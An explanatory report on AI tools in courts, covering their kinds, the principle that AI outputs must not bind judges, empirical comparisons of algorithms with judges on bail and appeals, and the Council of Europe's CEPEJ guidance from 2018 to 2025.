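# Human control and the non-binding role of AI outputs in judicial decision-making

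## What do AI systems do for judges, and when is an output binding?

Courts use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that ranges from transcribing hearings to drafting judgments. Most of this software is decision support, which gives a judge information, a score, a recommendation or a draft and leaves the decision to the judge. Nearly all the rules that lawmakers and judicial bodies have written on AI in courts share the principle that an output may inform a judge but may not bind one. An output is non-binding if the judge may lawfully disregard it and it has no legal effect until a human adopts it. A score that a judge must follow is therefore binding, and so is a judgment that a computer issues on its own, even if a judge can cancel it later.

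The main public inventory of this software in Europe is the *Resource Centre on Cyberjustice and AI*, an online list kept by the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ). CEPEJ is a body of experts from the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It collects data on courts and writes guidelines for them. National officials send in descriptions of the tools their courts use or plan to use. CEPEJ reviews these entries only to sort them and decide whether to publish them, so a description is usually close to the tool owner's own account. CEPEJ does not guarantee that the list is complete, and some of the systems on it are not AI.

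### The kinds of court AI

Of the tasks AI does for courts, transcription and anonymisation are the furthest removed from deciding the case. Spain has a system that turns recordings of trials and hearings into text, according to the Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), a copy of CEPEJ's list as of 19 February 2026. For anonymisation, *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), by the presidents of the German Higher Regional Courts, gives the example of JANO, which civil divisions in Baden-Württemberg have used since December 2025 to black out or replace personal data in court decisions. Because the court has already decided the case, an anonymisation mistake can expose a litigant's name but cannot change who wins. A transcription mistake could affect the outcome, since a judge may later write the judgment from a record that leaves out a witness's "not".

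Case-sorting software groups files so that a court can deal with similar ones together. In October 2022, one German higher regional court had more than 13,000 claims pending over false diesel emission values, many with filings of over a hundred pages. A system named OLGA helps the judges there classify such cases by their facts. This work is mostly clerical, but whether two cases are alike is sometimes the issue in dispute between the parties.

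Austria has a legal research tool that finds the citations in a court file and links each one to the right place in a legal database. Newer research tools use generative AI, which produces new text or other content. Brazil's labour courts offer all their judges and staff one such tool, ChatJT, which is trained on the courts' own case law. Generative systems are known to hallucinate, meaning that they present invented content as fact, such as a precedent that does not exist. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) distinguish output that contradicts the source text from output that adds something false to it. A judge can catch a summary that contradicts the file by reading the file, and an invented precedent by looking it up.

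A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or come to harm. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use in bail and sentencing. Its 137 questions draw on an interview and the person's criminal record, and it produces scores from 1 to 10 on 43 scales. A score of 8 means that the defendant ranks high compared with a reference group, not that they have an 80% chance of committing a new offence. Another American instrument, the Public Safety Assessment, scores people awaiting trial. In Catalonia, the prison service uses RisCanvi, which covers five outcomes, from violent reoffending to self-harm, in decisions on furlough and parole.

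Outcome prediction is rarer. Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council plans a model that would learn from anonymised decisions chosen by judges and look for recurring patterns and for inconsistencies between courts. The model is also supposed to draft decisions, so a single tool can fall into more than one category.

Drafting tools write the reasons or the order itself. At the local court in Erding, near Munich airport, a pilot project aims to extract the data from a passenger's claim against an airline and draft a judgment from it. CEPEJ's list describes this use only for simplified proceedings in which the airline has filed no defence. In 2019, the Hainan High People's Court in China applied drafting to a more contested area, using a system that picks out the key facts of a case and writes a judgment based on earlier decisions, to standardise sentencing.

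### A scale of influence

Outputs from the same kind of tool can carry different weight. The same risk score could be one line in a long file or a presumption that the judge has to argue against. It helps to order outputs by what someone must do to keep them from deciding the case.

A flight claim is a good test case because the law is fairly settled and the sums are small. Passengers may have a right to compensation for a delay of three hours or more, and *Air passenger rights*, a page from the German government's software company DigitalService, lists these claims among the most frequent in local courts. In a typical case published on the Bavarian law portal Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court in Erding awarded €250 plus interest for a cancelled flight. Suppose that in a similar case a passenger claims €250 and the airline answers that a storm forced the cancellation. The storm would free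 the airline from paying if it could not reasonably have avoided the problem. The court could use software in this case in five ways.

1. Information. The software extracts the flight number, date and sum from the claim and finds earlier judgments about storms. The judge reads the file, works out whether the storm really caused the cancellation, and writes the judgment. If the search results are useless, the judge leaves them aside.

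2. Recommendation. The software also proposes a result: allow the claim, €250. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has a system like this, Socrates, which examines each appeal and recommends precedents and a course of action, while the final decision always stays with a member of the court. In the flight case the judge still weighs the evidence, and may dismiss the claim without a word about the recommendation.

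3. A default that needs reasons to depart from. The case system has already entered "claim allowed" as the result. A judge who agrees confirms it. A judge who believes the airline has to explain, in addition to the ordinary reasons for the judgment, why the proposed result is wrong. The judge can still go either way, but one way takes a click and the other takes a paragraph.

4. A draft that takes effect once signed. The software produces the whole judgment, with the order, the facts, the reasons and the costs. The judge checks it against the file, corrects it or throws it away, and signs. Until the signature it is only text, and afterwards it is a judgment that the passenger can enforce.

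5. A decision issued without a human. The system allows the claim and sends the judgment to both sides. The judge does nothing, unless the airline objects and the rules then bring a person in.

Information, recommendations and drafts from an AI system are legally non-binding unless another rule obliges the judge to follow them. An automatic judgment binds the parties as soon as it is issued. A default is also non-binding, because the judge may lawfully reject it, but it makes rejection burdensome. This is why CEPEJ couples its rule that AI outputs shall never bind judges with a rule against making judges justify a departure.

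Digital procedure is a separate matter from all this. Since April 2026 a group of German local courts has been testing an online procedure for payment claims of up to €10,000, and as of that month it contained no AI. A passenger can file a claim on a screen and still get a judge who does everything by hand. (Where AI does help a judge to research the facts and the law or to apply the law to the facts, the EU's AI Act classes it as high-risk.)

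### Formal and effective control

A judge keeps formal control, the legal power to depart from an AI output, whether that output is information, a recommendation, a default or a draft. Effective control is formal control plus the information, time, skill and freedom to use it when the case calls for it.

Take the flight case again, with a complete draft that allows the claim. One judge opens the airline's weather report, sees that the airport was closed for the whole day, and rewrites the judgment. Another judge has sixty drafts to get through before lunch and looks only at the draft, which does not mention the weather report because the software worked from the passenger's claim alone. Both have exactly the same legal power to reject the text. The second judge has no occasion to use it, since nothing on the screen suggests that anything is missing. (This is probably a good reason for a pilot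 to start with cases in which the airline has filed no defence.)

The scale of influence does not directly measure effective control. A one-page summary counts as mere information, but if it leaves out a decisive fact and the judge trusts it, it affects the outcome more than a full draft judgment that the judge checks line by line. The scale shows the judge's legal role, but what the judge can do in that role depends on working conditions.

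An override is a human decision that departs from the AI recommendation. Overrides are the most visible sign of a judge's control, but they are hard to interpret. If the judges in a court never override, the software may be excellent or the judges may be inattentive.

The main psychological worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, even against other evidence. The Presidents of the German Higher Regional Courts describe two forms. People follow a wrong recommendation despite having contrary information, and they miss errors the system does not flag, because they have stopped checking. The Presidents say the danger grows when people routinely make many similar decisions. Flight and diesel claims require such decisions, so judges are most likely to rely too much on AI in the cases where courts most want its help.

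The court presidents also describe the default effect, in which people keep whatever option is already in front of them even when changing it would be easy. This effect does not depend on trust. A finished text works as an anchor, and departing from it feels like effort, so even a judge who is thoroughly sceptical of the software may still sign its draft. Telling judges to be critical of AI therefore addresses only part of the problem.

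### How common the tools are

In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed 43 member states of the Council of Europe about generative AI, and 33 replied. Of these, 46%, or about fifteen states, confirmed that their courts use it. Among the users, 74% named off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% named tailored ones, so at least a quarter named both. Respondents mostly mentioned summaries and other editorial help, and none reported using generative AI to estimate case outcomes numerically.

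These percentages are based on few answers, so one state more or less would move the split by six or seven points. A "yes" could also mean either that a whole judiciary uses the tools or that a single pilot court does. Official replies are likely to omit what CEPEJ calls shadow AI, the unauthorised use of commercial tools by people who work in the courts, so the true share could well be higher.

CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), adopted in June, lists 176 tools. Of these, 51 were added in 2025. CEPEJ classes 33 of the new tools as decision support, 25 as information and assistance services, and only 2 as outcome prediction. Many tools fall into more than one category, so the figures for the eight categories add up to 102, twice the number of new tools.

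The figure of 33 also calls for caution. The February copy of the list has 70 decision-support entries, but at least eleven are modules of a single Spanish suite for analysing and summarising documents, and nine more are general products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The list can also be out of date. It still shows FraUKe, a Frankfurt tool for assembling flight judgments, as a pilot, whereas the German court presidents record it as a completed project that produced a demonstrator in 2022. The trend towards decision support is probably real, since CEPEJ also sees courts deploying more language models for research and drafting. However, the counts do not measure how many judges rely on these tools or in how many cases. CEPEJ reports that states have no systematic way of collecting data on the effects, and that although AI reportedly makes legal work faster, there is so far no evidence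 that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

CEPEJ has received no reports of a fully automated decision-making process without any human supervision. This is as reassuring about judgments as a list built on official information can be, but it leaves room for automation in the earlier stages of a process. For example, the Greek Ministry of Justice's copy of the list includes, under decision support, a Dutch system called Justis that screens companies and other legal entities for possible misuse. It passes the high-risk cases to a human reviewer and discards the rest. No court is involved and the consequences for a discarded entity are presumably mild, but no human reviews the software's assessment in those cases.

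## Why should a human judge make the decision?

The rule that an AI output may not bind a judge rests on the belief that a person should decide. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, an article on European policy, reports that in 2020 the European Commission wrote that people should keep the final decision because only a judge can truly protect fundamental rights, weigh competing interests and keep up with social change. The article gives accountability and public trust as further reasons, and it cites the constitution of Lithuania, under which only judges administer justice. A constitution can settle who may decide without explaining why a country should keep that rule if software became better at the job.

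If AI became far more accurate than it is today, some of the reasons for having a human judge decide would lose most of their force, because they rest on the claim that people decide better. The argument that judges notice facts missing from the data is mostly of this kind. The arguments from independence and accountability would survive, because they concern who controls a decision and who answers for it. The arguments from dignity and the duty to give true reasons would also survive, although human judges often fall short on both. Public acceptance depends on people's opinions, which could shift either way.

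### The case for AI judges

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that courts should assess software by its output rather than its process. He proposes a blind contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing who produced them. Because the judges it would replace are imperfect too, the program only has to do at least as well as the average human to pass.

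Volokh would judge a program's legal opinions by how persuasive they are. A program that can write a convincing brief for either side could write the best argument for each possible result and then pick the most convincing one. Volokh would first use it as a drafting assistant. If judges kept adopting its drafts, the court could let it decide cases itself, provided that it explained its decisions and its makers could protect it from hacking.

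The promotion step is the weak point. A judge who adopts every draft may have checked all of them or none, so the adoption rate is poor evidence that the drafts are right. The blind contest is better evidence, but a panel that reads only the opinion cannot notice that it leaves out the airline's weather report. (Volokh does say that fact-finding needs a different test.)

Jack Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, goes further and imagines a new democracy in 2030 in which human legislators write the laws and a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, applies them. People can also check in advance how the model would treat something they plan to do. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who believe judges should stick to the words of a statute, have to welcome such a system. People who think judges should do more than that have little reason to accept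 his argument.

Much of the appeal of these proposals comes from the shortcomings of human judges, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on these in *Man and Machine*. In experiments, arbitrary starting figures influenced judges, and judges saw past events as more predictable than they were. In asylum and immigration cases, results vary enormously between judges even where courts assign cases at random. Judges who set bail say they weigh many factors, but in one experiment a simple two-factor rule best matched the decisions of 75.5% of participants.

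A 2005 change in American federal sentencing comes close to a natural experiment. Until then, judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a very simple algorithm. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts that differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. By one estimate, a defendant could get six months more just because the case went to a harsh judge. Some of this variation may reflect honest disagreement about how severe punishment should be, which is not an error in the way that a wrong forecast is, but the defendant serves the extra time either way.

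Human decisions are also slow. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes an AI tool Nevada planned for disputes over unemployment benefits, which would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. For someone who cannot pay the rent, a ruling this week may be worth more than a slightly better one months later. A human referee would still sign the tool's recommendation or, if they disagreed, revise it, and the department would investigate any discrepancy. But five minutes is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript, so most of the time saved would be time the referee would otherwise spend thinking about the case. Speed is a real argument for letting software decide, but it does little to justify having a human approve the software's recommendations in a hurry.

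Huq argues that people have a stronger claim to a correct decision than to a human one. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was wrongly flagged by an automated background check and could not get federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. Although her case seems to favor human review, Huq answers that a legal system should count all its errors, including the ones that human reviewers add. Reviewers would also hear from people whose claims the software had rightly refused, and they could not always tell those claims from ones like Taylor's. Wealth or education might also affect who appeals. Huq would rather fix the system for everyone, and he tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would at least require that the software not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the industry's usual standards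 of performance.

Huq limits his argument to frequent decisions with enough past data to learn from, such as welfare claims and the predictions behind bail and sentencing. He accepts that machines are unsuited to questions with an ethical element, and that many civil and criminal cases raise such questions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his idea more broadly, as a right to better decisions from humans or machines.

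### Comparing AI with judges on bail

Whether AI would make better decisions than judges is partly an empirical question, and bail is one of the easiest places to study it. The judge has to predict whether a defendant will return to court if released, and researchers can later check whether released defendants did.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use symbols to compare the software's prediction with the judge's. The software's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded information, such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information missing from the data, such as an expression of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the effect of tiredness. Knowing U helps the judge predict, but ε makes the prediction less reliable. The functions f and g differ because the software and the judge may not use the same facts equally well.

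Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes, or labels, exist only for the people whom judges selected for release. The outcomes of released defendants with the same record may be a poor substitute, because the judge may have acted on something that the record leaves out. If two men have identical files and the judge jails one because he threatened a witness in the corridor, the other man's good behaviour is weak evidence of what the jailed man would have done.

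Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in detail. They chose bail decisions because the law there gives judges little to consider besides risk. They also relied on the courts' random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and another releases 80 of 100. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two groups of 100 are alike on average, even in ways that no file records. The later behaviour of the lenient judge's 90 is on record, so a researcher can let the algorithm pick ten of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. This method doesn't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers ran simulations for them under a range of assumptions about how much the missing information mattered.

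In the simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A court could not have both gains in full. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm could also achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

The judges systematically gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Strict judges jailed more people at all levels of risk instead of focusing their extra detentions on the riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves, presumably because it reproduced their habits without their inconsistency.

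Some of these errors may have been deliberate choices. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) points out that New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. The algorithm's lead therefore comes only partly from better prediction, and partly from sticking to the statute's single aim. The simulation cannot show whether judges should ever look past that aim.

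Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a lower bound, so some of the other 80% may make them too. Letting an algorithm decide only where such mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. When the algorithm made every decision, whether the results were better depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

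Courts mostly use much simpler tools than the ones in these simulations. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, while the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the Assessment's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working alone, and that its cash bail recommendations were needlessly harsh. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments. Given a random defendant who later gets into trouble and a random one who does not, these tools give the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So although the bail simulations are good evidence that software can beat judges at this kind of forecast, they don't show that the software in a given courtroom does.

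Even with a better forecast, somebody would still have to decide how high a risk justifies jail. A court that lowers the threshold will jail more people who would have done nothing wrong. The court can use data to compare the harm from each threshold, but the data don't determine which threshold is right.

### A language model as appeal judge

For most legal questions, no later event shows who was right, so Posner and Saran compared an AI with judges on the same appeal. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a task that the researchers Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 American federal judges. The task was based on a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

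Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent either supported the conviction or pointed towards reversing it. In their view, the defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant, so someone who strictly follows the law should respond to the precedent and ignore the attitude.

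GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. It differed most from the judges when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that combination, the model upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 91% of law students who had done the same task and only about 40% of judges. Overall, the model responded to the precedent, and its decisions showed no effect of sympathy. The judges favoured the sympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that contradicted their own decisions, though the judges had only an hour for the whole case.

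Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, it often mentioned the defendant's remorse and then set it aside. When they asked for a legal realist approach, which allows a judge to look beyond the formal rules, it still upheld the conviction and defended the rule with policy arguments.

Posner and Saran then repeated the experiment fourteen times with other settings and newer models, the latest of which was Gemini 3 Pro. In twelve of the fourteen reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. GPT-4.1, however, came closer to the judges, and at one setting it tended to do the opposite of what the precedent advised. In four of the eight reruns with the full documents, the defendant's character did affect the result, once working against the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries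 they had to give GPT-4o had lost the subtle cues about character, but by their own account, those cues were in documents that GPT-4o received in full.

Gemini 3 Pro was "closer to students" than to judges but resembled neither group much. Its rates of upholding the conviction differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average and from the judges' by about 60, whereas the gaps for the older GPT-4o were 11 and 21. Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025, so the reruns do not cover models released in 2026.

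GPT-4o followed the rules more closely than the judges did, but this does not make it the better judge. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so the judges were free to depart from it. Remorse could also arguably be relevant to the defendant's intent. More fundamentally, people disagree about what a good judge does when a rule leads to a result that seems unjust. Formalists want the judge to apply the rule, so a test that scores fidelity to the rules measures good judging only by their standard. Realists expect some departures, since lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and think that such departures save the law from absurd results.

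Posner and Saran lean towards the judges, because the model decided like students and few people would want students on the bench. This argument is weak because students may be unfit to be judges for many reasons and still be right about one appeal. The argument also depends on the judges' departures being wise, which the experiment cannot show.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment, this one on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. The AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. This result is harder to explain away, because misreading a fact cannot be defended as wisdom. Posner would still leave close calls to people. "I want a human to flip the coin", he said,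 so that others can argue about it.

### What a more accurate AI would not change

The argument that judges can notice facts missing from the record is the one that progress is most likely to weaken. If noticing remorse or a threat in the corridor helps judges predict behaviour, their predictions should be more accurate, but the bail simulations suggest that noise in their decisions often outweighs this benefit. Courts could also record more of these facts. Huq adds that the law often makes only a fixed list of facts relevant, as a speed limit does, and in those cases an unexpected fact cannot change the result.

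Part of the argument still holds, since some facts matter because they show that a rule should not apply to the case at all. No measure of accuracy shows how often a judge should make an exception. Huq grants that human discretion can keep the law open to revision, though he thinks other institutions could do this too.

A related objection is that software judges people by statistics. Huq illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. One person walks past and sees blue, while another, who is out, infers from the odds that the screen is blue. If the screen was red, the first person may have faulty eyesight, but the second was just unlucky. A conviction based only on how people like the defendant usually behave would be like the second person's guess. It would also deter nobody, since the defendant would be convicted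 whatever they had done. But software can examine evidence about the individual, and judges can rely on statistics, so the objection is to convicting on statistics alone, whether a human or software decides.

Judges must also give reasons, so that the losing party knows why they lost and an appeal court can check the decision. Both need the reasons that actually led to the decision, because a good argument written afterwards can hide a bad motive or a mistake. Posner doubts that the reasons an AI gives are what drives its decisions. Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that accuracy would not solve this problem, because even a system that correctly predicted what a good judge would decide would do so through correlations in things like the syntax of legal texts. Huq replies that people supply the reasons earlier, when they choose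 the system's data and goals. Those choices may explain why the system works as it does, but a litigant would still not know why the court rejected her evidence.

Human judges' own conduct weakens this argument. None of the 31 judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it influenced them as a group. Judges who bend a rule for a remorseful defendant and then cite only the statute may do justice, but they do not give the reasons that moved them. It is therefore hard to defend human judging by praising both these quiet exceptions and the duty of candour. The duty still gives judges a standard to live up to, and an appeal court can press them on it. Whether an AI can meet the duty depends on whether researchers can find out how the model actually reached its result.

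Accuracy matters least to the right to an independent tribunal, which Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects, because even an accurate system has an owner. A justice ministry or company that can retrain the system can change the outcome of thousands of cases at once, whereas anyone putting pressure on human judges has to work on them one by one. Volokh's main worry about AI judges, that someone might hack them or exploit a glitch, is a version of the same problem. Having an independent body run the system would partly meet the objection, but every case would still depend on one set of choices. Huq accepts that human decisions can help to spread the state's authority among many people, but denies that this gives each individual a right to a human decision. A country choosing between human and AI judges can value that spread of power without recognising such a right.

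The argument from accountability also holds for very accurate systems, since even these will sometimes be wrong and somebody has to answer for the error. A judge signs the judgment and has to defend it with reasons. Huq prefers audits of the whole system to reviews of single cases. Audits suit recurring errors, such as those from faulty data, but they are less useful to a person who wants someone to take responsibility for one judgment. However, the accountability argument only works if the judge has really decided, because a referee who signs after five minutes takes the blame for a decision that was made by the software.

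Dignity is harder to define. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which people who focus on human error overlook. Huq distrusts the word; one survey found five meanings of it in US Supreme Court opinions alone. He also points out that being ranked by a powerful stranger in a few minutes can be humiliating, and that some people may prefer a machine because it does not judge them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in EU data protection law has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency by means other than a human in the loop. The dignity argument is probably strongest in criminal trials, where the court blames a person on behalf of the community, and weakest in cases like a €250 flight claim,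 where most passengers care more about getting the money than about having a human decide.

Public acceptance can favour the less accurate method. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and went back to human choices, which found far fewer. Courts have more reason than waterworks to care about public acceptance, because they need people to obey judgments they dislike. Some research links a chance to be heard by an official with greater compliance afterwards, though other researchers have challenged the evidence. The Regulatory Review suggests that the public may in time call for decisions by AI, and public acceptance would then be an argument against human judges.

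## What does the Council of Europe require?

The Council of Europe currently holds that an AI output can never bind a judge. CEPEJ, its expert body on courts, reached this position in steps between 2018 and 2025, and its wording became much stricter. CEPEJ can only advise, but the legal duty behind its advice comes mainly from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. Because the Convention dates from 1950, courts and governments have to work out how Article 6 applies to software.

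### User control in the 2018 Charter

CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) sets out five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency (with impartiality and fairness), and user control. CEPEJ wrote them for the companies that build court software, the officials who buy it, and the lawmakers who regulate it.

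User control means that users of AI in justice are informed and in charge of their choices. CEPEJ's first demand for user control is to "preclude a prescriptive approach", and a study attached to the Charter explains why. Suppose software calculates the average compensation that courts have awarded for a certain injury. If judges begin to award that amount because it is the average, it becomes a rule that no parliament has passed. The new awards then enter the next calculation and confirm the old figure, which CEPEJ calls the performative effect. CEPEJ accepts such averages as information about past awards, but not as instructions to a judge.

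A French trial gave CEPEJ another reason for caution. In spring 2017, the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tested software that analysed rulings from all French appeal courts, hoping to reduce excessive variation between decisions. The tested version added nothing to the judges' work. It confused words that merely appeared in a judgment with the reasons for the decision, and some of its results were plainly wrong.

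Under the next clause of the principle, judges and other professionals should be able at any moment to review the decisions and data behind a result, and should "continue not to be necessarily bound by it" in light of the specific features of the case. These belong together, because a judge who cannot see where a figure came from has little basis for rejecting it. But the freedom to depart from a result is weakly worded. "Not necessarily" leaves room for results that do bind, and the mention of specific features suggests that a judge needs something unusual in the case to do so. A judge who thinks that the software misunderstands the law on storms in every flight case would not clearly meet that condition. In a note presenting the Charter, CEPEJ (2018) said more simply that the judge should still be able to depart from the result, but it kept the reference to the particular case.

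In the next clause, "user" means the litigant. Litigants whose cases involve AI must be told in clear language whether the proposed solution is binding, what other options they have, and that they have a right to legal advice and to go to court. They must also be told if AI has already processed their case, and they may object to this so that a court hears the case directly.

The duty to say whether a solution is binding makes most sense for online dispute resolution, where a platform outside the courts settles small claims and the parties may agree to a fully automated result. CEPEJ wanted these platforms to disclose the automation and avoid looking like courts. It also wanted states to consider letting their courts review the outcome, especially if the litigant had consented to a process with no human involved. So in 2018 CEPEJ was willing to consider binding outputs outside the courts,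 as long as people knew about them and could still go to a judge.

The study also recognises that judges may hesitate to use their freedom to decide against an algorithm's prediction, because doing so means taking on more responsibility if things go wrong. CEPEJ thought that judges would be most reluctant where they have to win elections or can be personally liable for their decisions. It also saw a risk that governments would monitor judges who depart from the statistical norm. The five principles call for respect for judges' independence but contain no specific protection against this kind of pressure.

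### The checks and warnings of 2023

Five years later, CEPEJ turned the principles into a questionnaire, the *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023). It lists 14 risks and has 29 questions for officials to answer before their courts buy or develop an AI system. Some answers lead to the warning "you should reconsider deploying this AI system", for instance if nobody has clearly defined the problem the system should solve, or if a system that makes decisions cannot give proper legal grounds for them. If a system with this second limitation only helps judges, officials should check that the judges know about it.

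The five questions on user control are less demanding than the principle. They cover whether users can tell that they are dealing with AI, whether the results are likely to be wrong or misleading, and whether documentation and training exist. None covers whether a judge can reject the result, so a court could do well on all five with a system whose results its judges have to accept. The closest question is in the part on fundamental rights, where officials have to say whether a human alternative exists and whether people must opt out of the AI to get it. CEPEJ also lists "forced use of AI" among the 14 risks and attributes it to opt-outs that are missing or hard to find.

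Another weakness is that the officials assess their own system. In a completed copy for GIADA 2, an Italian system for sorting and allocating cases, the respondent answered that the system was unlikely to give erroneous or misleading results. The respondent therefore did not have to answer the question about safeguards against errors, which applies only if the respondent considers errors likely. The respondent also reported that users get no clear indication that they are using AI. The form does include a correction for this problem, which is to add a clear indication before deployment.

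In the same month, the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe's governments on the judiciary, issued its Opinion No. 26 on assistive technology, *Moving forward* (2023). The opinion covers AI that supports human judges, not AI that would replace them. It focuses more on who controls the technology than on individual outputs. In several member states the government, not the judiciary, is in charge of introducing it, and a few private companies control much of the AI. The people who choose a system's defaults and prompts can therefore limit a judge's freedom without giving an order. Officials could also use performance data from the software to set efficiency targets and criticise judges who miss them.

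The CCJE also describes how judges could gradually lose control. Judges who rely on software to find the relevant evidence may get out of practice at recognising it themselves. Eventually they may be unable to tell whether the software has chosen well, and will have to trust it. The CCJE writes, "What is intended to be supportive may thus become the de facto decision". They would still have formal control, since no law would have changed. The CCJE presents this as a possibility and cites no study showing that it has happened, but the mechanism is plausible.

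As a remedy, the CCJE suggests a legal framework in which any technology that helps judges decide has a basis in legislation. It also wants judges to have a real say in the design, and a body within the judiciary to supervise data protection, because supervision by the government or an ordinary data protection authority could threaten judicial independence. The CCJE is open to decision support. It suggests, for example, that an AI assessment of the merits could help judges evaluate their own conclusions. This is probably safer than starting from an AI draft, provided the judge reaches a conclusion before seeing the assessment.

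### The 2025 guidelines on generative AI

CEPEJ gave its strictest version of the rule in its guidelines on generative AI for courts, which it adopted in December 2025. They also cover what courts should not use the technology for at all. A language model may help to collect evidence during an investigation, but at trial it should not replace the judge's assessment of that evidence. CEPEJ would also keep generative AI away from cases that need a novel interpretation of the law, from recent rules whose meaning is still developing, and from the question of whether a law complies with the constitution or a treaty. (For countries outside the EU, it offers the practices that the AI Act bans as a further illustration.)

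Most of these exclusions rest on technical limits. CEPEJ argues that generative AI cannot develop causal theories, has no inherent understanding of what is true, and may handle new rules badly if its training did not cover them. These are claims about the models of 2024 and 2025, and they become weaker as models improve. CEPEJ also argues that people should decide constitutional and treaty questions even if AI became capable of answering them, because the answers affect how citizens have chosen to govern themselves.

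Where courts may use generative AI, CEPEJ starts from the principle that judicial authority belongs exclusively to judges. A court should therefore not delegate the decision, the legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to a machine. AI may only do auxiliary or preparatory work. Such work is hard to separate from legal reasoning, because CEPEJ also allows AI to propose drafts that incorporate case law, and these may well contain legal reasoning. The two positions are consistent only if the judge works through the reasoning and adopts it as their own.

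CEPEJ limits the risk by reserving drafting of this kind for the last of three phases, after courts have evaluated the earlier ones, and for highly standardised procedures with settled precedents. It says courts should run pilots on matters such as payment orders, small claims and standard fines, where all the evidence is in documents. A claim for €250 against an airline might qualify, unless the court has to hear a witness. Cases that involve children, fundamental rights or the loss of liberty need full human intervention, with AI used only for technical support.

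Litigants must also have meaningful access to a human judge, and CEPEJ wants states to prohibit the total automation of judicial decisions. If software sent out the flight judgment by itself, the court would break this rule even if the airline could object afterwards. The judge has "ultimate and exclusive responsibility" for the decision, whatever help they had. CEPEJ expects judges to understand the limits of their tools fully and to review every output thoroughly before using it. A judge with sixty drafts to review in a morning cannot do this, so a court that takes the duty seriously has to give its judges enough time.

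### From "not necessarily bound" to "never binding"

Under the heading of judicial independence, CEPEJ states that AI outputs "shall never be binding on judges". This wording drops the Charter's "necessarily" and its link to the specific features of the case. A judge can now reject an output because the case is unusual, because the output is legally wrong, or because they disagree with it.

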